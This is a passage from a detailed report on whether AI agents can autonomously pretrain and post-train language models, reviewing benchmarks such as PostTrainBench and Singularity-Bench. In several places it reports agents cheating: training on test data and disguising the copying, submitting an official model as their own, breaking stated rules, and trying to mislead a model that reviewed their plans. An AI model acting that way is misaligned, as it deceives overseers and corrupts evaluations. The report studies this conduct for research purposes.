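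The invented ideas matter more than their factor of 1.6 suggests, because some of them are useful outside the contest. Muon began as a speedrun record, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it. No agent has produced anything comparable in the speedrun. METR found four records that credit an AI agent, and rated all of them shallow or moderate in depth. One agent improved how the program reads memory. Another, called Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. All four records also credit a person, and nobody has published how much that person contributed or how many attempts failed. METR points out that recent human records are similar in depth, so four cases cannot show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

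Prime Intellect tested for novelty more directly. In one of its May sessions, the two agents could try only ideas that had passed a novelty check, and neither improved on the baseline. None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method either. This could reflect a real limit, but the set-up may also explain it. A contest that rewards every small gain favours reliable adjustments over ideas that need a lot of fixing before they work, and people have already spent two years looking for improvements on this small problem.

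Other researchers have asked agents to design new architectures. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, built a system in which some agents propose designs and others review them and write the code. The system created new designs by altering and combining parts of existing ones. It trained more than 1,000 of them, at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, keeping fewer at each larger size. The best designs beat known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba-2 on six of nine benchmarks. The agents could clearly produce working networks that nobody had built before, but it is harder to say whether these were better, because models this small often score close to chance on standard benchmarks, as the Olmo team found, and choosing the best of a thousand designs favours those that scored well by luck.

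### From small models to large ones

A gain on a small model is useful for the proposed test only if it also holds on a larger one. Karpathy's changes still helped when the model's depth was doubled, which is encouraging, but that is a small increase in scale. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer. An agent that keeps only what helps a tiny model within minutes would tend to discard such innovations. It would also learn nothing about dividing a model among thousands of chips or recovering when some of them fail. Still, Muon came out of a small contest and works on large models.

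An agent training a large model cannot try 700 changes at full size, so it has to predict which ones will work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,653 completed experiments from nine research set-ups. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each change would help before seeing the result. For five pretraining set-ups, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation rose to 0.73 when it could read records from the other four. When it had to pick three of sixteen changes to run, reading those records roughly halved the improvement it lost by missing the best one.

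The same change can help one recipe and harm another. Variants of Muon had mostly helped in the other set-ups, so a simple statistical method predicted that one variant would also improve nanochat. The variant made nanochat worse because nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, even without the records. However, all five models had between 100 million and 190 million parameters. The experiment tested whether knowledge carries over between recipes of about the same size, but a builder about to spend a large budget needs to know what will happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

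## Fine-tuning and learning from human preferences

Post-training takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers have let agents run the whole stage on models that people use. The agents have matched good human work in a few narrow cases, always with a score that people had defined.

### From worked examples to comparisons

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict each reply, token by token. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that only errors in predicting the reply are counted. The model learns by imitation, so developers need a good reply for every prompt, and the model gets no information about which of two fluent replies is worse.

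RLHF adds that information. People find it easier to choose between two replies than to write a good one, so developers have the model write two replies to the same prompt and ask a rater to pick the better one. They then fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to give each reply a single number, r. The numbers have to predict the raters' choices. Most developers link the two with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

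P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a reward of 2 and reply B a reward of 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters out of 100 would choose A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result.

The error for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The error is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, in which case training lowers A's reward and raises B's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no rater has seen.

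The language model then practises against the reward model. It writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Without a brake, the language model would drift towards replies unlike any that the raters compared. The reward model is unreliable there and may give high scores to padded, flattering or even meaningless text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting and train the model to maximise the average of

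r(reply) − β × ln(p_new(reply) / p_start(reply))

Here p_start is the probability the model assigned to the reply before this stage, p_new is the probability it assigns now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised a reply's probability from 1% to 20% and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. A reward of 2 then counts as 1.7.

This problem has an exact solution. The best new model's probability for each reply is the starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible replies and start out equally likely, with rewards of 2 and 1 as before. With β at 1, the new model chooses A 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, it chooses A 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1, it almost always chooses A. A weak penalty can therefore remove most of the variety from a model's replies.

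In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to avoid needing a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), treats the penalty term as if it were the reward and adjusts the language model until its own probabilities predict the raters' choices. The Olmo 3 team used a method of this kind to train on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Feedback from models and programs

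Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and developers have replaced many of them. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares replies using a written list of principles. Anthropic used these comparisons to make its model less harmful, but still used human comparisons to make it helpful. When an answer is either right or wrong, as in much of mathematics and coding, a program can check it and supply the reward without human raters or a reward model.

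In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists these checkable rewards as one of three main methods, alongside SFT and preference training. In the modern recipe he describes, the model writes new answers over many rounds, and a reward model or a language model acting as judge scores them. Human raters need not take part in every round. Developers rarely publish how many comparisons people still make, so the change is hard to quantify.

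It seems too literal to read "human feedback" as requiring people to rate the new model's answers, which would make any system that used an AI judge fail the proposed test. The judge learned what people like from earlier human ratings, so human preferences still reach the new model indirectly. Training only on checkable answers is further from the test's wording, because a program that compares numbers contains no preferences about tone, honesty or how much to say. A model trained only in this way could be excellent at mathematics but unpleasant to use, and its builder would have skipped the part of the job that RLHF was meant to do.

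### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents post-train a model with almost no guidance. In each run, the agent got one of four base models with 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. It could use any method, but it could not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or start from a different model. The overall score covers all 28 combinations of model and benchmark, and gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training brought smaller gains.

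In one run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short Python functions. It found a dataset of about 203,000 coding examples, filtered out those that resembled the test, and started training. Training timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and repaired a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and the model scored 28.7% on the benchmark. A final round of training on 30,000 examples produced a score of 37.3%, compared with zero before fine-tuning.

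| Percent | Overall | Function calling | School maths | Python | Science | Contest maths | Health | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 29.2 | 43.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 5.0 | 18.8 | 7.8 |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 62.8 | 45.5 | 40.2 | 18.5 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 7.4 |
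| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 52.5 | 55.9 | 30.2 | 23.7 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 0.6 | 17.3 | 10.1 |
| Base models, examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 22.6 | 5.1 | 19.1 | 7.2 |
| Base models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 1.3 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average score, but most of the gain probably came from teaching them to follow instructions and format answers. The base models scored 8.5% on the multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would give 25%, because they often failed to answer in the required form. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised their overall score to 18.1% without any training. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored about five points higher. Their advantage in function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other software) accounts for all of this lead under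 the benchmark's weights. Across the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models did slightly worse than base models with examples in the prompt.

Agents also had a few clear successes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. On the same benchmark, an agent raised Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. These are real gains on a small budget, but the official versions also have to chat, write code and handle many languages, while the agents could sacrifice those abilities to improve function calling.

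None of the agents used RLHF, and all relied mainly on SFT. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second step, and their reward was a simple check for the correct answer. One attempt used DPO, and no agent trained a reward model. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents can't do RLHF, since they had no raters and little time, and Singularity-Bench gives agents a separate reinforcement-learning task. Some agents also stopped after two or three of their ten hours.

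The table stops at models from early 2026. Scores had been rising quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 17.1% for Opus 4.5 two months later. Agents built on newer models such as Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may well do much better. But results at this scale are limited evidence about the most capable models. Lambert says that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pretraining already was at the start of 2023.

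Agents also broke the rules. Rank and colleagues had a language model read each agent's code, and gave each flagged run the untrained base model's score. In the later rounds of testing, this judge flagged five agents a total of 23 times for using test data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times, stating in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one model and submitted the official version instead.

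Some violations look more like mistakes. The part of the function-calling dataset labelled "train" holds the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it repeatedly. The same agent achieved the 89% on Gemma, so that figure depends on whether the judge was right to clear the run. In another case, the agent noted early on that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data. It did so after several hours and many failed attempts, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context window.

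Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results only weakly support this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

### Workflows written by people

Some of the agents' failures are mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid, such as packing training examples together incorrectly or using the wrong format for conversations. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) gives the agents this kind of engineering experience in written form.

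Before training, their workflows require the agent to inspect how the benchmark presents its questions, build data in the same form, and check that data for duplicates and leaked test items. The agent must train with one fixed software package and try a small run before a large one. After training, it runs the real evaluation, reads 15 randomly chosen answers, and decides whether the main problem lies in the data, the training or the format. It then logs what it did and uses the log to set a goal for the next round.

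| PostTrainBench score | Bare agent | With workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1 | 19.6 |

The score of 26.9 is higher than any agent's in *PostTrainBench*, but only about half of what the official models achieve. The weakest agent gained the most, as one would expect if the workflows mainly prevent basic errors. The gain for GPT-5.4 is less certain, because Rank and colleagues measured 20.2 for the same bare agent, three points below Yu and colleagues' figure, and that difference is almost as large as the gain. Yu and colleagues also used a slower chip, Nvidia's H20.

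To see which parts of the workflow mattered, the team removed one at a time and repeated the tests on Qwen3 4B. The full system scored 32.6, and the agent with no workflows scored 26.7. Without the data instructions, the score was 29.1. Without the evaluation, logging or training instructions, it was 24.0, 24.1 and 20.2 respectively, all lower than with no workflows. Either the parts depend heavily on one another or the scores are very noisy.

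Removing the evaluation instructions raised the share of evaluation commands that failed from 7.6% to 22.8%. Removing the log and planning rules raised it to 19.6%, because the agent lost track of which model it should test. With the full workflows, the agent sent a trained model to evaluation 111 times and kept seven improvements. The bare agent did so 86 times and kept five. The workflows helped the agent complete more experiments, but most of its ideas still failed.

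These instructions are a human contribution to the result. They don't disqualify it under a loose reading of "autonomously", because people wrote them once and any agent can reuse them, much as a new engineer reads a manual. But they show that agents in mid-2026 still benefited from having the routine parts of the job spelled out.

### A competition entry built over four rounds

Shi and colleagues at Amazon built a system that worked without human intervention on a 30-billion-parameter model, much larger than those in *PostTrainBench*. The model competed on logic puzzles in which it had to work out a hidden rule, for example in bit patterns or equations. The system scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and on 1 June 2026 it stood eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

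People supplied the base model and a tested set of programs for preparing data, training and evaluation, which already scored 0.80 on the leaderboard. The system could change the recipe but started each round from these programs, so that results stayed comparable. The system then raised the score from 0.80 to 0.86.

Eight identical agents ran in each round. One repeated the baseline to show how much scores varied by chance, and the others each tried a different change. Another agent summarised the results, and a managing agent then revised the plan for the next round under rules it could not edit. The developers had first tried separate agents for data, training and evaluation, modelled on a human team. That design failed because each agent built on half-finished work from the others and nobody could tell which change had caused a result.

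| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents trained the model on more equation puzzles, which they had found it was weak at. This raised its score on those puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score jumped, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. When an agent trained the model on fewer equation puzzles instead, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score did not. For the fourth round, the managing agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and looked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score even if the internal score fell.

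Shi and colleagues are too generous in regarding this as a discovery. Their reason is that the system changed what it counted as evidence, but people had already written fixed rules instructing the managing agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch the gap between them. The agents deserve credit for running experiments that explained the gap, which many of the data-selecting agents described earlier failed to do.

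The system checked the leaderboard after every round and used it to plan the next, so 0.86 is also not a score on untouched questions. Human contestants could adapt to the leaderboard too, so the comparison with them is still reasonably fair, but it rests on one run, one model and one type of puzzle. The team has also run the system on Nvidia models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, which shows that it can operate at that size, but there were no human entries to compare the results with.

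### Training away unwanted behaviour

Puzzles and function calls have correct answers, so it is easier to train a model on them than to train it not to deceive or flatter its users. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten alignment failures, which are cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. They include deception, reward hacking, inventing facts, revealing private information and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. The work comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme.

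For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They shared a literature review, a forum and a leaderboard. Each agent wrote a short paper describing a method, trained a small open model (2 billion to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one chip and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not train the model on text from a stronger one, so any improvement had to come from the method.

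The score for one benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered:

(trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks. If a method scores 0.5 on one benchmark and 0.08 on another, the mean is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2, and if it fails to improve one of them, the mean is zero. This prevents an agent from winning by fixing only one version of a problem. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

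The agents improved all ten behaviours. The top method for each behaviour also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the unwanted behaviour in nearly all simulated conversations in which another model tried to provoke it. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not carry over. The success therefore depended on the range of benchmarks, which people had chosen and checked.

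These agents used preference methods much more than the agents in *PostTrainBench* did. Of the methods targeting power-seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly with DPO. About three-quarters of the methods across all ten failures used answers the target model had written. No human raters took part. This is good evidence that agents can carry out preference training when someone has already defined the preference.

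Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety and had each published on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the team's figure of $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for that long costs about $130, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours.

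The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test it, see a score and try again. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, which is unsurprising for untested proposals. A researcher who could run even ten experiments might have done much better. The result supports the weaker conclusion that automated search with constant feedback beats an expert's untested first proposal.

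In a separate experiment on human guidance, the team compared 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Since the agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature, this shows only that one extra idea made little difference.

The experiment closest to the proposed test used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the model's score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours. After Anthropic's full alignment training, the released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Sonnet's solution used only about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat in 2023.

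So an AI system can do a substantial part of this work on a production model. But the early version had already received some training in good behaviour, and Sonnet chose its best solution using the same audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's full training also has to cover far more than ten behaviours.

Cheating was rarer than in *PostTrainBench*. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods the team reported came from those attempts. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In most of the others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

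### Deciding what good behaviour is

In all of these experiments, people had decided what the agent should aim for. Even for creative writing, *PostTrainBench* defined a good answer as one that GPT-5 mini preferred to a small reference model's answer. Someone building a new assistant has to decide how blunt it should be with a person in distress, or when it should refuse a request that is probably innocent. Reasonable people disagree about such cases. Asking raters does not settle them, because raters sometimes prefer flattering answers to correct ones.

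Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure, so an agent has no score to improve. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, or having agents turn a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation. Both would automate part of the work, but somebody would still have to recognise the first examples as failures.

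An agent could write its own standard and train the model to meet it, but the standard would be hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results neither people nor agents can reliably judge. Errors could then build up unnoticed, and a developer could become confident in an unsafe model even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. The experiments above cannot test whether this would happen, because each used a score that people had agreed on beforehand. The proposed test has the same gap. It requires state-of-the-art results, so a system could pass without deciding how a model should behave, as long as the people who wrote the benchmarks had already done so.

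## Carrying out every stage of development

The experiments described so far each covered one part of the work, usually with different agents and budgets. A builder has to carry out all the parts, in order, on the same model. Two projects from late 2026 come closer to doing this. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave the same agents a task at each of six stages of development, and the start-up Mirendil had agents write nearly all the code for a new model.

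### Six tasks and eleven agents

Singularity-Bench is named after the point at which agents could take over AI development completely. A team including researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia released it in November 2026. They ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex or both, for a total of 11 agents. The agents had no internet access and started each task with fairly basic code. As human baselines, the team ran published recipes and widely used software on the same hardware.

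Four of the tasks gave the agent 12 hours on four GB300s, Nvidia chips that are newer and much faster than the H100. In the pretraining task, the agent designed a language model and trained it from random weights on 8 million web documents. The score was the model's perplexity on 4,007 other documents. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction error per token, so a model with a perplexity of 13 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

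For mid-training, the agent continued training Llama 3.2 1B, a small base model from Meta, and could choose from about 700 billion tokens of supplied text. The team then gave every submitted model the same five hours of reinforcement learning and tested it on competition mathematics, Python functions and hard science questions.

The reinforcement-learning task used GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The agent had to write a system in which this model attempted command-line tasks, programs checked the results, and the model learned from its attempts. In the fourth task, the agent built an inference engine, the software that runs a finished model for users. The engine served a 320-billion-parameter model to simulated coding agents. The score was the income the engine would earn per chip-hour at fixed prices.

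The last two tasks were shorter. The agent had six hours and one chip to write a harness for coding agents, and four hours and 16 chips to write a program that manages a cluster by deciding which of 28 models to load, and where, as requests arrive.

Claude Code with Opus 5.5 did best, after $425 of model use. The last column of the table gives its score relative to the human baseline, inverted for perplexity because lower perplexity is better.

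| Task | Measure | Opus 5.5 | Human baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Perplexity (lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 | 1.11 |
| Mid-training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 0.319 | 0.175 | 1.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | Share of tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.99 |
| Inference engine | Dollars per chip-hour | 11.52 | 8.18 | 1.41 |
| Agent harness | Average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 | 1.07 |
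| Cluster management | Timely replies × completion rate | 0.510 | 0.460 | 1.11 |

The overall score, which the team calls the Singularity-Index, is the average of the six ratios:

(1.11 + 1.82 + 0.99 + 1.41 + 1.07 + 1.11) / 6 = 1.25

Opus 5.5's ratios on the six tasks add up to 7.51, compared with 6 for an agent that equalled every baseline. Mid-training accounts for 0.82 of the excess and inference for 0.41, together about four-fifths of it. The ratios on the other four tasks average 1.07. Because the agent was far ahead of the baseline on two tasks and close to it on the other four, it would be misleading to say that it was 25% better than people at building AI.

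The ratios also depend on the units. The pretraining gain is 11% in perplexity but about 4% in the underlying error per token, which fell from 2.65 to 2.55.

### How the agent won at pretraining

Opus 5.5 measured how fast the chips ran before it chose a model size, and started its main training run after 44 minutes. It trained a model with 680 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back, on 21.6 billion tokens. The human baseline came from OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and had 1.07 billion parameters trained on 31.4 billion tokens. Opus 5.5 beat the baseline using about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, half the baseline's 2.4 × 10²⁰ or so.

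The baseline used more compute in the same 12 hours, partly because it used 8-bit numbers and Megatron-LM, a mature training library from Nvidia. Opus 5.5 used its compute more effectively. It trained with Muon, while OLMo 2 uses AdamW, a version of Adam. Its batches, the groups of text the model processes before each update, were half as large, which gave it 1.4 times as many updates. The OLMo 2 schedule lowers the learning rate gradually to 10% of its peak and drops it to zero only in the last 1.3% of training. Opus 5.5 lowered the rate steadily to zero over the last 40%, and tied the schedule to the clock so that it would finish before the deadline.

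The smaller model's size alone is unlikely to explain the win, though Zhou and colleagues list it among the reasons. Both models were trained on about 30 tokens per parameter, and at similar ratios the model trained with more compute is normally better. The gain probably came from changes to the optimizer, the batches and the schedule. The team did not test these changes separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

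The OLMo 2 baseline was probably not well tuned for a 12-hour run. The Allen Institute designed its recipe for runs of trillions of tokens, about a hundred times longer than this one. Zhou and colleagues did fit the schedule to the shorter run, and they also tried Olmo 3 7B, which did worse. But another entry in the contest, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, beat the baseline using the same optimizer and a model of almost exactly the same size. It reached a perplexity of 13.33 after training on little more than half as many tokens.

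Results from the NanoGPT speedrun suggest the same. Prime Intellect reports that the winning improvements are mostly to the optimizer, along with schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer. People who specialise in short runs already knew much of what Opus 5.5 did. Agents that could not see those specialists' solutions fell short of the human record. So perhaps current agents can beat a standard recipe applied to an unusual budget, but not yet the best recipe people have made for that budget.

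The win still involved real engineering. The supplied software could not compile fast code for the GB300. Five agents, including Opus 5.5, repaired it, and their training ran at 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each chip, compared with 307 to 513 for the five agents that did not. The agents that repaired the software also produced the five best models.

### Large gains and near ties

Llama scored 0.095 after reinforcement learning with no mid-training. Mid-training on PRISM, a published mixture of mathematics, code and science, raised the score to 0.175, and mid-training on Opus 5.5's mixture raised it to 0.319 with slightly fewer tokens. More than half of PRISM's tokens come from raw web pages and code, while 97% of Opus 5.5's came from worked reasoning. Opus 5.5 kept examples with verified answers and put them in the format that the later stage would use. When it found in its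 own trial tests that the model wrote whole programs where the task called for a function, it added examples of functions.

Some of this gain comes only from better formatting, as in *PostTrainBench*. The short reinforcement-learning stage mostly taught models how to present an answer, so a model that could already do this had an advantage. Two other agents, running on Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, focused on short, well-formatted answers. They scored 0.201 and 0.178, about level with PRISM, and solved only 9% to 11% of the competition mathematics. Opus 5.5 taught its model to reason at length and finish within the limit, and that model solved 29%, a difference that format cannot explain. However, no model did clearly better than guessing on the science questions.

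Opus 5.5's inference engine earned more because it handled waiting requests better. It completed 983 requests, compared with 705 for SGLang, a widely used open-source engine, although both typically produced text at the same speed. At every step, coding agents resend a long conversation that the engine has mostly processed already. Opus 5.5's engine stored that earlier work and gave priority to requests with little new text, while SGLang took requests in the order they arrived. With Opus 5.5's engine, nine out of ten requests received their first token within half a second, compared with 12 seconds for SGLang.

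The comparison with SGLang has the same weakness as the one with OLMo 2. The team ran SGLang with its published settings for this model, whereas the agent had 12 hours to fit an engine to one kind of traffic. An experienced engineer with the same 12 hours might also have reordered the queue.

The reinforcement-learning baseline suited its task better. Miles, an open-source training framework, has a published recipe for training this same model on this kind of work, and the team made only modest changes to it. Opus 5.5 tied with this baseline, and no agent beat it. The untrained model solved 38% of the tasks, the model trained with Miles solved 54%, and the one trained by Opus 5.5 solved 53%. Each trained model solved 18 tasks that the other missed. The tie is a strong result for an agent that had to build most of the training system itself, but it suggests that some of the larger wins depended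 on baselines made for other purposes.

Reinforcement learning also had the most instructive failures. At 16-bit precision, an update of about one millionth is rounded away for most weights. The three leading agents dealt with this by either keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights or making larger updates. Kimi K3 in Claude Code restarted each round from a 16-bit copy and lost almost everything the model had learned. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex submitted a model after a single update, and its export program left out some of the trained weights. Losing updates or weights in these ways doesn't cause a crash, so an agent may not notice unless it compares the new model with the old one.

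The harness result is close to a tie. Opus 5.5's harness was tested against Claude Code, which Opus 5.5 itself was running in, on five tasks with three different models. Opus 5.5's harness led by 0.030, less than half of the 0.067 that one extra bug fix adds to the score. Claude Code did better on the other tasks, which involved writing fast code for chips. Claude Code may also have been at a disadvantage, since Anthropic builds it for its own models and the three in the test came from other companies.

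In cluster management, Opus 5.5 gained mainly by stopping models on the same chips from slowing each other down. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex also beat the human baseline, and its model use cost 21 cents.

### How reliable the agents were

The other ten agents averaged 0.60. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.97 and Opus 5 reached 0.80, while agents running open-weight models scored between 0.22 and 0.70. Eight submissions failed and counted as zero. Without them the average ratio would be about 0.70, so the failures only partly explain the low average.

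Only five of the 11 agents produced a valid result on all six tasks. Six inference engines failed, most of them when the team tested them on mathematics questions after the simulated traffic. Those engines ran out of memory, crashed or stopped answering in time. One agent lost its pretraining run when it sent a badly formed command after 53 minutes, ending the session before it had saved a model.

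Even the best agent's results may vary a lot between attempts. The time budgets add up to 262 chip-hours per agent, and the team reports around 350 including evaluation, so each agent probably had one run per task. Zhou and colleagues did repeat the inference task with Opus 5.5 at four lower reasoning settings. It beat SGLang at two of them and lost at the other two. All four runs stopped early despite instructions to use the full 12 hours, the shortest after 3.8 hours, and the longer an agent worked, the higher its engine scored. Stopping early is a serious weakness in an agent meant to build a foundation model, because the main training run might last for weeks.

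A larger project would also need several agents at once. When the team allowed the agents to start helpers on the inference task, neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol did so. The team then required at least five delegated jobs. Opus 5.5, at a lower reasoning setting than in the main test, raised its income from $7.31 to $10.32 per chip-hour. It gave the helpers that wrote and tested code their own chips. GPT-6.1 Sol kept the chips to itself and gave its helpers small repairs. It never redesigned the engine, which it had done when working alone, and its income fell from $9.70 to $2.09. The team ran each condition only once, so some of these differences could be chance. A plausible explanation for GPT-6.1 Sol's drop is that, according to the logs, it spent over a quarter of its actions on coordination and completed eight full tests instead of 21.

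### Six tasks do not make one model

An AI system that succeeded on all six tasks would still not have produced a foundation model, because each training task starts with a different model. The model that Opus 5.5 pretrained was not used after the perplexity test. Mid-training started with Meta's Llama instead, and reinforcement learning started with a much larger model from Z.ai.

In a connected project, the builder's earlier choices affect later stages. For example, lowering the learning rate to zero gives a good score at the deadline, but a developer who plans to continue training might prefer to stop at a higher rate. Mistakes can also stay hidden until a later stage. Three agents in the mid-training task left Llama worse after reinforcement learning than it would have been with no mid-training, usually because the model had learned to imitate long reasoning without learning to finish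 it, or to answer in the wrong form. In a connected project, an agent might discover this only after running the next stage, which it would then have to repeat.

Connected stages could also make some things easier. A builder that has trained its own base model knows what text the model has seen and can plan the later stages around it. Only the mid-training task tests any connection between stages, because its score depends on a later stage. Opus 5.5 did very well on it, but the team fixed the later stage in advance, so the agent could not change it when something went wrong.

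The benchmark also leaves out data collection and training on human preferences, which are both parts of the proposed test. The team supplied all the text and practice tasks, so agents didn't have to collect any, though choosing among 700 billion tokens is still a real problem. Programs marked the answers in both reinforcement-learning stages, and nobody checked whether the models were pleasant, honest or safe to talk to.

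The scale is also small, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 9,000 times as much compute as Opus 5.5's run. Singularity-Bench is therefore good evidence only for the loosest reading of "beat the state of the art", which is beating a human-built recipe on the same budget, and only for one stage at a time.

### Attempts to connect the stages

In Nvidia's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, an AI agent carried out a few connected steps of post-training. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, installed the training software, invented a task in which a model counts objects in pictures, wrote the program that runs the task, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on it. The model's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%. The agent designed the task itself and may have made it very easy to learn, so the improvement is mainly evidence that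 the steps worked together.

Nvidia also gave the agent written guidance on where to store files and how to remember its work. Nvidia says an agent may otherwise lose track of its objective after a long session or a lost connection. People still set the goals, reviewed progress and made the final decisions.

Mirendil's project is much larger. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta founded the company after leaving Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Mirendil wants to sell other organisations a system that does an AI researcher's work, including designing experiments, evaluating models and running the next round of training.

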